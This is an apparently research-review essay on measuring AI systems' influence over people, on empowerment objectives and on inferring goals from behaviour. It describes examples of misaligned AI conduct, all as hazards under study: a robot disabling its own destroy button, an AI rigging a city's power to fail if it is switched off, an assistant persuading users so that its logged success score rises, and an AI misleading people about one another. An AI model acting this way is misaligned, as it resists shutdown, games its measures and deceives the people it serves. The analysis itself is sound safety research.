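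A low value doesn't prove that people have little influence. Suppose the assistant delivers the first report correctly but always mixes up the other three in the same way, so nobody who asks for one of those three gets it. If people want each report equally often, they succeed 25% of the time and the floor is zero. But anyone who worked out the pattern could get any report they wanted, as with the interface that swapped two goals.

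A high value guarantees people influence only over the goals on the list, and only within the chosen period. They may still be unable to manage without the assistant, or may want what they want because the assistant talked them into it.

### Influence that people keep but use badly

People can also keep all their options and still be led to use them against their own interests. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. It calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that they have false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Its example is someone who cares about a forest but, short of time, asks an AI to write their comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates their position, they have lost something, but a measure based on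 channel capacity would not fall, because they could have written a different comment.

An automated tool rated each conversation's potential for this kind of harm. The most common severe type, a distorted view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In feedback data from late 2024 to late 2025, moderate or severe cases seemed to become more common. Sharma and colleagues are unsure why, and the mix of people who give feedback may have changed. The researchers mostly measured potential harm because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next.

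Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so asking people whether they are happy with an AI system is a poor substitute for measuring their influence.

### Assistants trained to empower people

Several researchers have gone further and made human empowerment the objective of an AI system. In *AvE*, Du and colleagues (2020) added a term for human empowerment to an assistant's reward. They approximated empowerment by how much the person's reachable final states varied. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues (2024) used contrastive estimation to maximise the effect of a person's actions on later states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues trace how these methods developed.

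In one test by Du and colleagues, the assistant helped a pilot land a simulated spacecraft. When the empowerment term had too much weight, the assistant tended to override the pilot and hover, because a craft in the air has more places to go than one on the ground.

An assistant that helps its user may harm someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put a user, a bystander and an assistant on a 5-by-5 grid with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each walked to a target, which then reappeared elsewhere. One kind of assistant learned to maximise the user's effective empowerment over three steps, and another learned to infer the user's target and help them reach it, but neither objective included the bystander.

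After training, the researchers checked whether the bystander had less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. They did this in 100 random layouts for each of four levels of ability:

| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost influence: empowerment objective | Bystander lost influence: goal-inferring objective |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% of layouts | 49% |
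| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Also freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two objectives was statistically significant only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander as interference and froze them to stop it. In the empowerment calculation, the bystander was modelled as moving at random, so the empowerment assistant already allowed for the interference and had less reason to stop it. The low 27% figure may therefore depend more on that modelling choice than on empowerment itself.

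The comparison with a random assistant also affects the results. In one layout, the bystander started trapped behind a box that the trained assistant never moved. An assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free the bystander, so the trained assistant counts as disempowering them even though it did nothing to them. Any drop counts under the paper's definition, however small, so the percentages don't measure how much influence people lost.

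Yang and colleagues also added the bystander's empowerment to the objective with equal weight. The change raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user collected less reward as a result.

### Cannell's proposal and the replies

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI alignment, has proposed that an advanced AI should maximise the empowerment of others, including humanity. He reasons that people's long-term goals are hard to learn and may change, but that almost any of them will be easier to achieve with more options. For example, two people with different plans for retirement both benefit from having savings. Cannell would use empowerment only for people's long-term goals, and have the AI learn their short-term wishes directly.

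Critics replied that people often want to give up options. A tourist on a deep-sea submarine trip and a protester who volunteers to be tied to a tree both choose to spend several hours unable to do much. An AI designed only to maximize empowerment would favor saving money and never spending it. Cannell answered that the AI could discount the future at the same rate as people do. He also thought that the spacecraft hovered because of a short time horizon, since a pilot with limited fuel and years of life ahead has more options after a safe landing.

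That seems right about the spacecraft, but it leaves the problem of choosing a horizon long enough that the AI doesn't hover and short enough that it doesn't hoard. A longer horizon also makes the switchboard problem worse.

Another objection was that an AI could increase people's empowerment by changing their preferences. If an AI makes someone hungrier for power, and they then collect more resources than they otherwise would have, their future empowerment has increased, but most of us would say that the AI has wronged them. Cannell replied that a highly capable AI could more easily just give the person the resources. This may be true, but the person's safety then depends on manipulation being inefficient, since the objective doesn't rule out manipulation.

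We could try to hold the person's original goals fixed. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* judges outcomes by those goals and defines disempowerment as the value the person could originally have attained alone minus the value they can expect with an AI adviser. Someone with a 60% chance of success alone and a 45% chance with the adviser has lost 15 percentage points. But people also change their minds for good reasons, and the paper leaves for future work the cases where the adviser changes the person's goals.

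It is also unclear whose empowerment should count. Cannell acknowledged that recognising someone's future self is hard, for example after technology has greatly altered them. Heitzig and Potham expect similar difficulty in deciding who counts as human. An AI that maximises people's total power may also sacrifice some people to benefit others. Suppose two people have 1 bit of power each, and the AI could take one person's only bit to leave the other with 20. Doing so would raise the total from 2 bits to 20.

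Heitzig and Potham's formula for a group avoids this result:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

Here I is each person's power, and ξ (xi) determines how much extra weight the formula gives to those with the least power. With ξ = 1, P is 0 when two people have 1 bit each, and just below 0 when one has 20 bits and the other none. P stays below 0 however much the stronger person gains, so no gain can make up for the weaker person's loss of 1 bit.

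An AI that values people's power may also have a reason to protect itself. In a theoretical example from Heitzig and Potham, a robot can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. It usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because destroying the robot would permanently remove the power that its help gives people. Anyone who wanted a reliable way to destroy the robot would regard this as a failure, even though the robot had correctly maximised its measure.

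### How training can spoil the measure

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the satisfaction floor for monitoring only, because rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement. For example, suppose the assistant with four reports sends the right one half the time and otherwise sends one of the other three at random, so the floor is 0.21 bits. If it learns to persuade four out of five disappointed users that they had really wanted the report they got, the log records a success rate of 90% and the floor rises to 1.37 bits.

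The users have no more influence than before. In this example, what they originally wanted shares 0.21 bits with what they received, so the other 1.16 bits exist only in the log. Before training, the floor was accurate because the assistant had no reason to affect the records. A system under pressure to raise the floor could also influence which goals are on the list, when a period ends, or who labels the results.

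Human approval, which developers already use in training, has a similar problem. Sharma and colleagues found that even a model trained to score responses for being helpful, honest and harmless sometimes gave the more disempowering response a higher score.

Heitzig and Potham try to limit the damage through *soft maximisation*, partly because they expect their measure to miss some important aspects of power. The AI chooses actions with probabilities proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is an action's score in bits and β sets how strongly the AI favours high scores. If the persuasion trick scored 1.16 bits more than honest work, the AI would be about 2.2 times as likely to use it with β = 1, but more than 3,000 times as likely with β = 10. Soft maximisation weakens the incentive to exploit an error but doesn't remove it, and a low β also makes the AI less likely to choose actions that really help.

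Heitzig and Potham also warn that their AI might give people false beliefs about one another. For example, it could tell everyone that everyone else will cooperate, if this made people's goals easier to attain. Heitzig and Potham's measure would count this as a gain, because people really could achieve more. Whether it is a failure depends on whether we think people have a right to the truth even when it leaves them with less power.

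### Why an AI's gain need not equal people's loss

An AI system can gain influence without people losing any, because capacities don't add up to a fixed total. If an AI system gains control of an unused telescope that it can point in any of eight directions, it gains 3 bits and nobody loses anything. Heitzig and Potham describe an AI whose research makes people more powerful but makes the AI more powerful still, because only it can understand some of the findings.

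People can also lose far more influence than the system gains. A system whose only choice is whether to destroy a key has 1 bit of influence. If the key lets its owner choose which of 1,024 archives to open, the owner could lose 10 bits.

Sometimes everyone loses influence. Suppose a person controls the switch of the xor lamp and an AI system controls the wiring. If both choose at random, neither has any control over the lamp, although either would have 1 bit of control if the other's choice stayed fixed. In gradual disempowerment, many institutions and AI systems could similarly react to one another so unpredictably that nobody controls the result.

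In what Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*, people lose control of society but may gain options. If economic growth doubles the number of products that people can choose from, their influence over what they own rises by 1 bit. Meanwhile, AI systems might be deciding what almost all of the economy is for. To detect this loss of control, an evaluator would have to choose outcomes such as laws, investment and land use, and measure how much people as a group can still influence them.

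The most serious gap in this measure is that people's influence can remain unchanged until an AI system takes it away. Suppose a system has the passwords to a city's power grid but has never used them. Given its present behaviour, the city's residents have as much influence as before. An evaluator could instead calculate how much influence they would keep if the system used its abilities to reduce it as much as possible, which might be almost none. But this requires the same knowledge of untried actions as calculating the system's potential empowerment.

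## Inferred utility functions: what they reveal and what they miss

If we knew what a system wanted, we could better predict what it would do with the passwords to a city's power grid. A system that wanted more computing power might divert electricity to its own servers, while one that only wanted to win at chess would probably leave the grid alone. Such predictions are the best argument for inferring goals, because they apply even to influence that a system has never used or doesn't have yet.

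Knowing an entity's goal can also help us predict its behaviour in situations that nobody has tested. If we know a driver's destination, and not just their usual turns, we can predict their route even when a road closes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a reward function is usually a much shorter and more robust description of a task than a policy. However, it is difficult to infer the goal from a record of behaviour.

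### Inverse reinforcement learning

*Inverse reinforcement learning* reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting with behaviour and searching for a reward function that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, this set always includes a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy then gets the same total reward, so every policy is optimal.

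Other candidates are harder to dismiss. A reward of 1 at the northern tip and 0 elsewhere would explain why the robot keeps going there from the middle of the plus-shaped grid. So would a reward of 1 at all four tips, since north is then as good as any other direction. But if someone blocked the northern arm, a robot with the first reward function would have no reason to go anywhere, while one with the second would go to another tip.

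Ng and Russell preferred the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward, which gives no margin, and favours the reward at the northern tip alone. However, nothing in the robot's behaviour shows that the widest margin is the right criterion.

### One habit, three explanations

So far, we have assumed that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function combined with a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both parts.

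Suppose that each day, the system with the grid passwords can leave the power on or cut it, and it always leaves it on. At least three explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward for leaving the power on | Reward for cutting it |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-rational: picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Habit: leaves the power on whatever the reward | 0 | 0 |

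Longer records can't separate the three explanations, because all three predict every day perfectly. Testing the system in new environments can't separate the rational explanation from the anti-rational one either. The anti-rational explanation reverses both the reward and the planner, and the two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same in every environment.

The reversal therefore doesn't affect predictions of what the same system will do, but it matters when someone uses the reward without the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann are concerned with an AI that infers a person's reward function and then maximises it competently. Such an AI would cut the power if it accepted the anti-rational explanation. An evaluator has a similar problem if a system's planning may improve. The system might leave the power on because it wants to, or because it wants to cut the power and is bad at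 planning. A more capable version would still leave the power on in the first case but would cut it in the second.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't find the right explanation by choosing the simplest one. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. The three explanations in the table are close to this minimum. For example, a short program can build the rational one by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. A realistic description of a person, with their actual wishes and particular biases, would be longer. The exact opposite of that description is about as complex, since it needs only two extra minus signs. The argument depends on which programming language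 we use to measure length, so they claim only that it holds for "reasonable" languages.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about the reward or the planner, which observation alone can't provide. We make such assumptions all the time. When a beginner at chess loses their queen, we assume they wanted to win and made a mistake.

### What stronger assumptions can recover

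A common assumption is *Boltzmann rationality*, that an agent follows the soft maximisation rule from the previous section. The rule is usually written with e^(βQ) instead of 2^(βQ), where Q is the action's long-term value. This assumption makes mistakes informative. If an agent always presses the best of three buttons, we learn nothing about the order of the other two. If it presses the three 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, we learn the full order and, if we know β, the size of the gaps. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch also resolve the ambiguity for agents with entropy regularisation, which get a bonus for varying their actions.

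But values are not rewards, and some ambiguity about rewards remains. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit the data equally well, even when the data are infinite. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that two reward functions lead to the same Boltzmann-rational policy exactly when they differ by a combination of potential shaping and S′-redistribution.

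*Potential shaping* adds rewards that always cancel out in the long run. Suppose each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%, and we add 9 for entering a room, −1 for each step the agent stays there and −10 for leaving. An agent that enters and leaves one step later gets 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. An agent that enters and stays forever also gets 0 in total. These rewards never affect a choice, so not knowing them does no harm.

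*S′-redistribution* moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. Suppose a system keeps requesting access to a server, and an operator approves half of the requests. The system might get a reward of 1 for each request, or a reward of 2 for each approval and nothing for a refusal. Its behaviour is the same either way, because the average reward per request is 1. If the operator starts approving 90% of requests, a request is still worth 1 in the first case but 1.8 in the second. The two explanations therefore start to make different predictions just as the system gains more access.

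An evaluator could distinguish them by changing the approval rate. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Amin and Singh's result that observing an optimal agent under every possible set of transition probabilities resolves this kind of ambiguity. Only the reward's unit and zero point remain unknown, and they don't affect behaviour. In practice, evaluators can try only a few environments and don't know that the system acts optimally.

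Comparisons between whole histories reveal more than individual actions do. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that if a Boltzmann-rational person compares fully described histories, their choices determine the total reward of each history up to a constant, and therefore the optimal policy. For example, if β is 1 and they pick one history over another 73% of the time, the total reward of the history they favor is about 1 unit higher. Researchers can easily ask a language model for thousands of such comparisons.

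### Utility functions from stated choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers repeated questions with the order swapped, then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, which gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

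P(x preferred to y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the utilities of two outcomes each have a variance of 1/2 and their averages differ by 1, the model should choose the outcome with the higher average 84% of the time.

The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle 25% of the time. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

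Some of the fitted preferences directly concern influence. Models of all sizes moderately favoured outcomes that would give an AI non-coercive power, but larger models had stronger preferences against outcomes involving coercive power. Larger models were also less favourable to future changes in their own values, though Mazeika and colleagues point out that this does not show the models would resist such changes.

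Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They calculated such exchange rates by fitting a curve, U(N) = a ln(N) + b, to the utility of saving N lives in each country. If a is small, a slight preference can produce a large exchange rate. Suppose a is 0.2 for both countries and each outcome's utility has a variance of 1/2. A ten-to-one exchange rate then requires a utility gap of only 0.46, which means choosing the favoured country 68% of the time when the numbers of lives are equal.

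Coherent choices also don't show that a model has a goal. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) includes a control test in which models ranked organisations and other entities alphabetically with near-perfect consistency. This doesn't imply that the models want the world to contain more things with names early in the alphabet.

### Asking the question differently

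*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated the comparison of lives on GPT-4o, using 11 countries. The model favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale.

GPT-4o may have learned to give the neutral answer because it is the acceptable one, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model may deny such preferences if asked directly. But the forced choices could also be little more than tie-breaking. In that case, they would matter only when a system can't stay neutral, such as when it must decide who gets a scarce medicine. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that when 24 language models could say that they had no preference or that it depends, they did so for 48% to 100% of stated choices.

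Other changes that shouldn't matter also affected the answers. When Khan and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options in an opinion survey, or asked for full text instead of a number, models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes coherence about economic content, such as risk and return, from insensitivity to irrelevant details. The models it tested rarely produced preference cycles, but their choices still depended on such details.

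*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that models' choices involving risk have become much more stable as the models have grown larger and more sophisticated. It suggests that newer models increasingly calculate the expected value of each option. If so, the stability may come from the arithmetic and be a poor guide to how a model would act when it can't do the calculation.

### From choices to actions

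Slama and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether stated preferences predict what models do in separate conversations. They measured five models' preferences among 72 entities, then asked the models for donation advice. The advice matched the preferences closely (rank correlation 0.94 to 0.98). The models also refused more often when the advice involved entities they preferred less.

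The models' preferences had a much weaker effect on the quality of their work. When correct answers to reading questions would supposedly earn money for an entity, two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern and two showed no clear relationship. On complex agentic tasks, preferences had no detectable effect. The researchers kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so models that reason at length might behave differently.

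Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences affect the quality of their writing and translation. They fitted utility functions to the choices of seven models, and these functions correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. They then told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model ranked either high or low. A panel of other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome the model had been offered.

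| Change to the prompt | How often the judges preferred the changed version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Added instruction to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome instead of no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges could detect the difference. The results for harmful outcomes also show that consequences can affect a model's work, although this may reflect training against harmful requests more than the model's own ranking of outcomes. A model might also care about an outcome but not believe that a sponsor would fund it.

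Some evidence supports the other side. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when an agentic task leads to a donation, how long models persist depends on who would receive the money.

Preferences may affect what a model chooses to do more than how well it does it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) required 20 models to perform the tasks they chose. They criticise earlier studies for calling preferences "revealed" when the choice was hypothetical. In *Alignment Revisited* (2025), for instance, models gave general principles and then said what they would do in a scenario, such as whether they would divert a runaway trolley, but had no task to carry out.

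In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models tended to choose the shorter version of tedious tasks, such as sorting words, and did so less with creative tasks. They also strongly avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear. More capable models had stronger preferences with fewer cycles. A model would typically choose its favourite type of question over its least favourite 97% of the time. This is better evidence that preferences guide action, but the models were only choosing which task to do next. None of these last three experiments gave a model new authority and checked whether its fitted utilities predicted how the model would use that authority.

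Some researchers try to separate preferences from beliefs and mistakes. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask a model how likely each possibility is and what it would decide, then find the weighting of possible errors that best explains its decisions. For example, suppose a model recommends treatment whenever it thinks a disease is at least 10% likely. If it is minimizing expected harm, it treats a missed case as nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Without the model's probability estimate, we couldn't tell whether it was cautious or overestimated the risk. According to Wang and colleagues, this research found only moderate coherence.

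*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) combines a set of choice tests from economics and assumes that models are Boltzmann-rational apart from occasional random lapses. The analyst can then estimate preferences and errors together, but only by assuming what form the errors take. If the real errors are systematic, the method may misclassify them as preferences.

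### Measuring goal-directedness

A utility function can fit a system's behaviour well or badly, and *Measuring Goal-Directedness* turns the quality of the fit into a score. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, compares two predictions of the system's actions. One assumes that the system pursues a given utility function U with some degree of reliability β and is otherwise as random as possible. The other gives every action the same probability. With N available actions, the score for a single decision is:

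MEG(U) = max over β of the average of log₂ [p_β(a) / (1/N)]

Here p_β(a) is the probability of the system's actual action a under the goal-based prediction. Suppose the system at the power grid leaves the power on 90% of the time, and U is 1 when the power is on and 0 when it is off. With the best β, the predicted probability of leaving the power on is also 90%, and the score is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits. The score would be 1 bit if the system always left the power on, and zero if it did so half the time.

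If we don't know the goal, we can calculate the score for many utility functions and take the highest. If we didn't restrict these functions, every predictable system would get a high score, because we could always invent a utility function that rewards whatever it does. In the paper, the analyst can therefore define utility over variables other than the actions, such as later states. The score is zero for anything the system can't influence, so we couldn't say that a system pursues good weather if its actions don't affect the weather.

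The measure does not resolve Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity. If β can be negative, a system that cuts the power 90% of the time also scores 0.53 bits for U. Under U, the system is an agent that reliably fails to keep the power on, but we could equally describe it as an agent that wants the power off.

The paper tested the measure only in small simulated worlds. Mazeika and colleagues soon tested whether language models value some situations as means to an end, which is a related sign of goal-directedness. They described 20 scenarios in which each of two starting situations could lead to a good or a bad result, with different probabilities. In larger models, the utilities of the starting situations more closely matched the chances of reaching the results the model preferred. The match disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. So the models' choices seem to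 reflect which situations lead to which results, but the test used stated preferences and did not show that the models would act on them.

### Evidence from inside the model

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof assumes that the observer sees only behaviour. Researchers studying an AI system can also examine its network. If they found one part that evaluates outcomes and another that uses the evaluation to choose actions, they could rule out the explanation that the system acts from a fixed habit.

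Mazeika and colleagues trained *linear probes*, which calculate a weighted sum of a network's internal activity, to predict an outcome's utility from the activity produced by a description of that outcome alone. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices. The network therefore contains information about how it will rank an outcome, but the probes don't show that it uses this information to decide. An internal signal for how pleasant a description sounds might predict the ranking equally well.

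Changing a model's internal activity is a stronger test. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) asked models to divide money between themselves and someone else, and most preferred equal splits. Adding a learned pattern, known as a *control vector*, to the models' internal activity shifted their choices, which is evidence that something inside the network influences the choice. But rewording the task to hide its social context also shifted the choices, so a preference that researchers can locate and change inside a network may still depend on the wording of the task.

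*Measuring Goal-Directedness* proposes, as future work, defining candidate utility functions over a network's hidden activity and checking how well they predict its actions. Researchers could then discover a goal they had not thought to list.

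## Whether influence without goals tracks danger better than inferred goals

Someone who must decide this week whether an AI system may run a country's payment network can't wait until researchers learn to find goals inside a neural network. They could leave the system's goals aside and measure how much it is able to change. The argument that this is a better guide to danger than an inferred utility function has four premises:

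1. An AI system can do great harm only if its actions can greatly change outcomes that matter.
2. We can measure how much its actions can change without knowing its goals.
3. Inferred utility functions are too uncertain to rule out great harm.
4. The measured influence rises with the danger.

The first three are roughly right if we state them carefully. The fourth is false when influence is measured in bits, and fixing it means giving up part of what made goal-free measures attractive.

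### Harm without control

An earlier section described a program that can only delete files. It looks like a counterexample to the first premise, because its channel capacity is zero but it could ruin a company. The premise still holds if "change" means the difference between the world with the program and the world without it. But channel capacity doesn't measure that difference, so the argument would need a different measure.

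*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* has a measure that fits better. It defines the power of an AI adviser as the furthest the adviser could move events from the course they would take without it. The distance is the *total variation*, which is the largest difference the adviser makes to the probability of any set of results, and it runs from 0 to 1. Under the same definition, a program that is certain to delete every file would score close to 1, even though it has no choice about what it does.

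However, a program that is certain to turn every screen blue would also score close to 1, because the screens would not have turned blue without it. Total variation measures whether a system makes a difference, but not how bad that difference is.

Harm by omission poses little problem for the premise that harm requires influence. An AI system that monitors a building can do harm by staying silent during a fire, but silence and an alarm lead to different results, so the channel from its actions to the residents' safety has positive capacity. Harm from many small systems is harder to reconcile with the premise, since each may have almost no influence. The premise is then true only of the whole group, so an evaluator has to measure the systems together.

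### Pairs that no goal-free measure can rank

Evaluators must choose which outcomes to look at, but they can do so without knowing the system's goals. A less obvious difficulty with the second premise is that the ranking of some pairs of systems depends on the goal.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* compares a wealthy person who can't leave the house with a poor person who can go anywhere. Each can do things that the other can't. One position is certain to be at least as powerful as another only if it offers every possible future that the other offers. It is then at least as good for every utility function, and empowerment, POWER and similar measures all rank the two positions in the same order. Otherwise, the measures may rank them differently.

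*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) examines four ways of ranking situations by power and finds that each leaves many pairs unranked. Its example depends on whether an agent has a single outcome it wants to avoid or a single outcome it wants to attain. A simpler case shows the same reversal. Suppose there are 12 possible outcomes. One system can choose between two lotteries, each of which picks at random from its own six outcomes. Another has to accept one fixed outcome half of the time, but otherwise gets whichever of the 12 it chooses. The special outcome is equally likely to be any of the 12:

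| System | Chance of avoiding one bad outcome | Chance of getting one good outcome | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses between two lotteries | 100% | 17% | 1 bit |
| Has a free choice half of the time | 96% | 54% | 1.73 bits |

Empowerment ranks the second system higher. But a system whose only goal is to avoid one outcome, such as being switched off, is better off with the two lotteries.

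This objection matters less for many of the decisions people face. Suppose a company considers giving its AI agent another password without taking anything away. The agent could still do everything it could do before, so its influence can't fall, whatever its goals are. Goal-free measures are therefore more reliable for judging whether a change adds influence than for comparing two very different systems.

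### What an inferred goal can rule out

The third premise draws on the fact that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and that a model's stated preferences can change with the wording of the question. Someone who studies AI preferences could reply that "ruling out" harm is an unreasonable standard, because we can still use uncertain evidence to judge how worried to be.

For example, suppose one system in a hundred has harmful aims. A test catches 80% of these systems but wrongly flags 5% of the benign ones. If a system fails the test, the probability that it has harmful aims rises from 1% to about 14%. If it passes, the probability falls to about 0.2%, so either result is useful evidence.

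But 0.2% may still be far too high for a system that could cause a catastrophe. The figure is also valid only if a harmful system doesn't know how to pass the test. If it does, passing is almost no evidence that it is safe.

Correctly inferring that a system has a benign goal may not show that it is safe. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues from a theoretical model that an agent can seek power simply because it wants to reduce its uncertainty and keep its options open. The paper therefore extends the concern about power-seeking to an AI scientist motivated only by curiosity, which might want as many computers and telescopes as it could get.

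We could predict this behaviour from an exact utility function and a good model of the world, but an evaluator who learned only that the system "wants scientific truth" probably wouldn't. So the third premise is right that inferred goals can't currently rule out great harm, but they can still give people good reason to worry.

### One switch and twenty lamps

Suppose one AI system controls a switch that opens a dam above a city of 100,000 people. The switch has two positions, so the system has 1 bit of influence. Another system can turn each of twenty lamps in an empty house on or off. It can produce 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 patterns of light, which gives it 20 bits. The second system has twenty times as much measured influence as the first, even though the first is far more dangerous.

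Channel capacity ignores what the results are. Song and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of this problem when they point out that, in a salary negotiation, one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones.

Averaging over goals doesn't correct the ranking. With independent random rewards, the system at the dam still ranks lower, with a POWER of 0.67, while the system with the lamps has almost 1. A system that could do one terrible thing very well and nothing else would also score low on almost any long list of goals.

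Capacity tracks danger even less well when the switch is unreliable. If the dam opens only 1% of the time when the system throws the switch, the capacity drops to 0.005 bits, even though a 1% chance of drowning a city is still a grave danger. Each lamp still counts for a full bit.

We could try to fix this by describing the outcome more coarsely, as either "the city floods" or "the city doesn't flood". The dam switch then has 1 bit and the lamps have none. But if the outcome variable is whether any city floods, a system that could flood ten cities at once gets the same 1 bit as a system that could flood only one.

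A better repair is to weight outcomes by harm. We ask how much worse the system could make things, on average, if it tried to do as much harm as possible:

| System | Capacity | Average deaths it could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable dam switch | 1 bit | 100,000 |
| Dam switch that works 1% of the time | 0.005 bits | 1,000 |
| Twenty lamps in an empty house | 20 bits | 0 |

This puts the three systems in a sensible order, but it reintroduces values, because someone has to decide that a flood is worse than a dark house, and by how much. It also makes the measure goal-based, because the last column shows how well each system could attain one particular goal, doing harm. That is the optimal value V* from the section on power, with harm as the reward.

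Using these weights seems acceptable for safety purposes, because they reflect people's values rather than the AI system's goals, which the argument set out to avoid relying on. Almost everyone agrees that drowning a city is worse than turning off some lamps, even if they disagree about what a good future would look like, so very rough weights are enough for that comparison. The weights become controversial when the harms are different in kind, such as when one system could crash a currency and another could publish everyone's private messages.

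### Power from giving up options

Even if we choose the right outcomes, a system can become more powerful while its number of options falls. Suppose someone would pay up to $10,000 for a used car, and the seller would accept $5,000. The buyer makes a binding commitment never to pay more than $5,000, and the seller can verify it. The seller's best move is now to accept $5,000. If offers come in steps of $1,000, the buyer has reduced the offers that could buy the car from six to one, or from 2.58 bits to zero, and may have saved thousands of dollars.

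An AI system could use the same tactic. Suppose it arranges for a city's power to fail if anyone switches the system off, and no one can cancel the arrangement. The system has fewer possible futures to choose among, because it can no longer be shut down harmlessly, but its operators have a strong reason to keep it running.

An evaluator could still detect this danger before or after the system makes the commitment. Beforehand, the system's potential empowerment over a long enough horizon already includes the option to make it. Afterward, the operators have lost influence, because they can no longer switch the system off and keep the lights on. But an evaluator who watched only for increases in the system's own empowerment would miss the change, because a system's empowerment can drop suddenly when it uses its influence.

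### Influence through what people believe

Song and colleagues also acknowledge that empowerment doesn't capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs, decisions and actions. An evaluator could in principle include this influence by making people's decisions the outcome variable, but nobody can rerun a person's year with different advice to see how their decisions would change.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* models how such influence could grow. Its everyday example is a driver who at first checks an assistant's directions but stops because they are usually right. A year later, the driver has the same goals but can't find the way without the directions.

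In the model, ε is the share of a person's decisions that follow the AI's advice. Each message m can increase this reliance, which fades if the AI stops encouraging it:

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(m)(1 − εₜ)

Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η(m) is how strongly the message encourages it. Flattering messages, for instance, might have a high η. Suppose that δ is 0 and each message has an η of 0.1. The person has two options and always takes the first unless the AI persuades them to take the second. We can then calculate the capacity of the channel from the AI's next recommendation to the person's decision:

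| Messages so far | Decisions that follow the advice | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 bits |
| 1 | 10% | 0.05 bits |
| 10 | 65% | 0.45 bits |
| 20 | 88% | 0.73 bits |

An evaluator who measured the AI's influence only on the first day would find none. Checking the effect of each message wouldn't be enough either, because a message can increase reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway.

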